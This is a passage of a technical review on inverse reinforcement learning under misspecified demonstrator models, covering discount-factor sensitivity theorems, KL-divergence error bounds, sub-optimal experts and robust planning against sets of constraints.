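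The results on discounting are harder to dismiss. Let Φ assign any number to each state. Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step does not affect a demonstrator with discount factor γ, because the additions cancel over a whole run except for a fixed amount at the start. If the learner assumes a γ of 0.90 but the demonstrator's is 0.91, the additions no longer cancel and leave a discrepancy of 0.01 × Φ(next state) at each step. With Φ = 1,000 in some states, rewards that are equivalent under the learner's model can differ by 10 per step for the demonstrator.

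Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor γ, or about how the environment responds to actions, no error bound below 0.5 on their scale holds for every reward. These theorems cover exact optimality, Boltzmann noise and the model with a bonus for randomness. They concern the worst case over all possible rewards, so they might not apply to a learner that could exclude rewards with large cancelling parts. That learner would have to be right that the true reward is not one of those.

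A wrong β, by contrast, does no harm in this setting, because it only rescales the inferred reward. But when the reward is known and the constraints are inferred, overestimating β can produce a false ban, as it did for the driver who took the worse of two legal routes.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they begin with a negative theorem. For any problem with continuous actions, any set of recordings and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error in the reward's parameters of more than half the largest possible. This happens even though the demonstrator differs from the model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence in every state and the recorded actions are the ones the demonstrator is most likely to take.

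The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings. If the probability density is about 1, multiplying it by a billion over an interval one trillionth wide adds only about 0.001 to the total probability, but it multiplies the likelihood of an action recorded in that interval by almost a billion. Real biases are unlikely to fall on exactly the recorded actions, so Hong and colleagues regard the example as contrived.

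Their positive theorem excludes such spikes. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strictly curved, dome-shaped function of the reward's parameters, with curvature at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less popular as a parameter rises may not become popular again as it rises further. The theorem also assumes that the recordings single out one reward. Then:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × D

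D is the KL divergence of the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's model, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. With c = 1 and D = 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. Halving this bound on the typical error requires reducing D to a quarter of its value.

Hong and colleagues also bound D when the learner assumes the wrong discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed γ of 0.90 and a true γ of 0.89, their formula gives D ≤ 9.1. The bound on the squared error is then about 18 for c = 1, which is too large to be useful if the parameter lies between 0 and 1. The guarantee shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but the model may have to be very good before the bound is informative.

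The experimental results look better than the bound. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the pad's position from the policy's behaviour, using increasingly accurate models of the policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the models improved, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

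The two groups' apparent disagreement about whether a slightly wrong discount factor is dangerous comes from their different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data, and in Lunar Lander the learner had a single unknown number to find. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, and object that in most real problems many rewards fit equally well. They also point out that two rewards can have nearly identical parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders. An engineer has reason to rely on Hong and colleagues' favorable result when estimating two or three well-chosen weights, but not when training a large neural network to represent an unknown reward.

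### Three ways to respond

A learner whose error model may be wrong can assume less about the errors, learn what they are, or prepare for several possibilities. The table applies each response to the drivers who all keep to 0.8 when the limit is 1. In every row except the third, the learner also assumes that the drivers are safe.

| Response | What the learner must have | Inferred limit | Speed it can justify | What can go wrong |
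|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume small random noise | A value of β | 0.8 | 0.8 | It forbids legal speeds |
| Assume only a value gap of at most 0.2 | A correct bound | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 | Too small a bound excludes the true limit |
| Learn the drivers' habit | Similar roads with known limits | 1 | 1 | It breaks the limit if the habit differs here |
| Plan against a set of limits | A set that includes the true limit | 0.8 or more | 0.8 | It never goes faster |

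A bound on the value gap applies whether the loss comes from habits or noise, because it limits only the size of the loss. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and knows an upper limit on each weaker expert's value gap. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal expert takes action A, and a weaker expert with a gap of at most 0.2 takes action B. The optimal expert's choice shows only that A is at least as good as B, but the limit on the weaker expert's gap also shows that A is better by at most 0.2.

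With a discount factor of 0.9, total rewards can reach 10, so an action that the optimal expert avoids could be worse by up to 10. If a deterministic weaker expert with a gap of at most 0.2 takes that action, the action can be worse by at most 0.2. Weaker experts narrow the possibilities only where they act differently from the optimal one.

Obtaining this information requires extra data. Poiani and colleagues prove that including weaker experts never makes the learning problem easier in the worst case, and can make it much harder if those experts act randomly. The number of samples needed from each weaker expert can grow at least in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which they take their actions. The method still needs one optimal expert, unlike the theorem by Kim and colleagues described earlier.

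More recordings cannot make up for a loose bound. If the bound allows a gap of 0.5, the speed limit could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3, whether the recordings cover ten drivers or a million. A bound of 0.1 would wrongly put the limit at 0.9 or less.

Learning the habit is the only response in the table that recovers the lost speed, but it is also the only one that risks making the learner go too fast. Suppose drivers travel at 0.4 on a road with a known limit of 0.5. They may keep to 80% of any limit, or they may stay 0.1 below it. On a road where they travel at 0.8, the first habit implies a limit of 1 and the second a limit of 0.9. A learner that assumes the first habit when the second is right will break the limit by 0.1. A second road with a different known limit would show which of these two habits is right, but people may have other habits, or behave differently on familiar roads. The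 learner therefore needs known limits on roads much like the new one, and enough recordings of each road.

Planning against a set of models means choosing only behaviour that is safe under all of them. CoCoRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, is an extreme case that in effect plans against every linear constraint the demonstrations allow. It needs no error model, but it loses 0.2 because of the drivers' habit for as long as they keep to it.

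The set can also include demonstrators who are slightly unsafe. If the drivers at 0.8 might be exceeding the limit by up to 0.1, the limit could be as low as 0.7, so the learner has to drive more slowly than anyone it has observed. Each possibility added to the set can only reduce what the learner may do. When the learner is inferring goals, the set must exclude some possibilities that fit the data perfectly. If it contains both a reward and its negative, the learner can do no better than 0.5, as with the passenger who may love speed or hate it.
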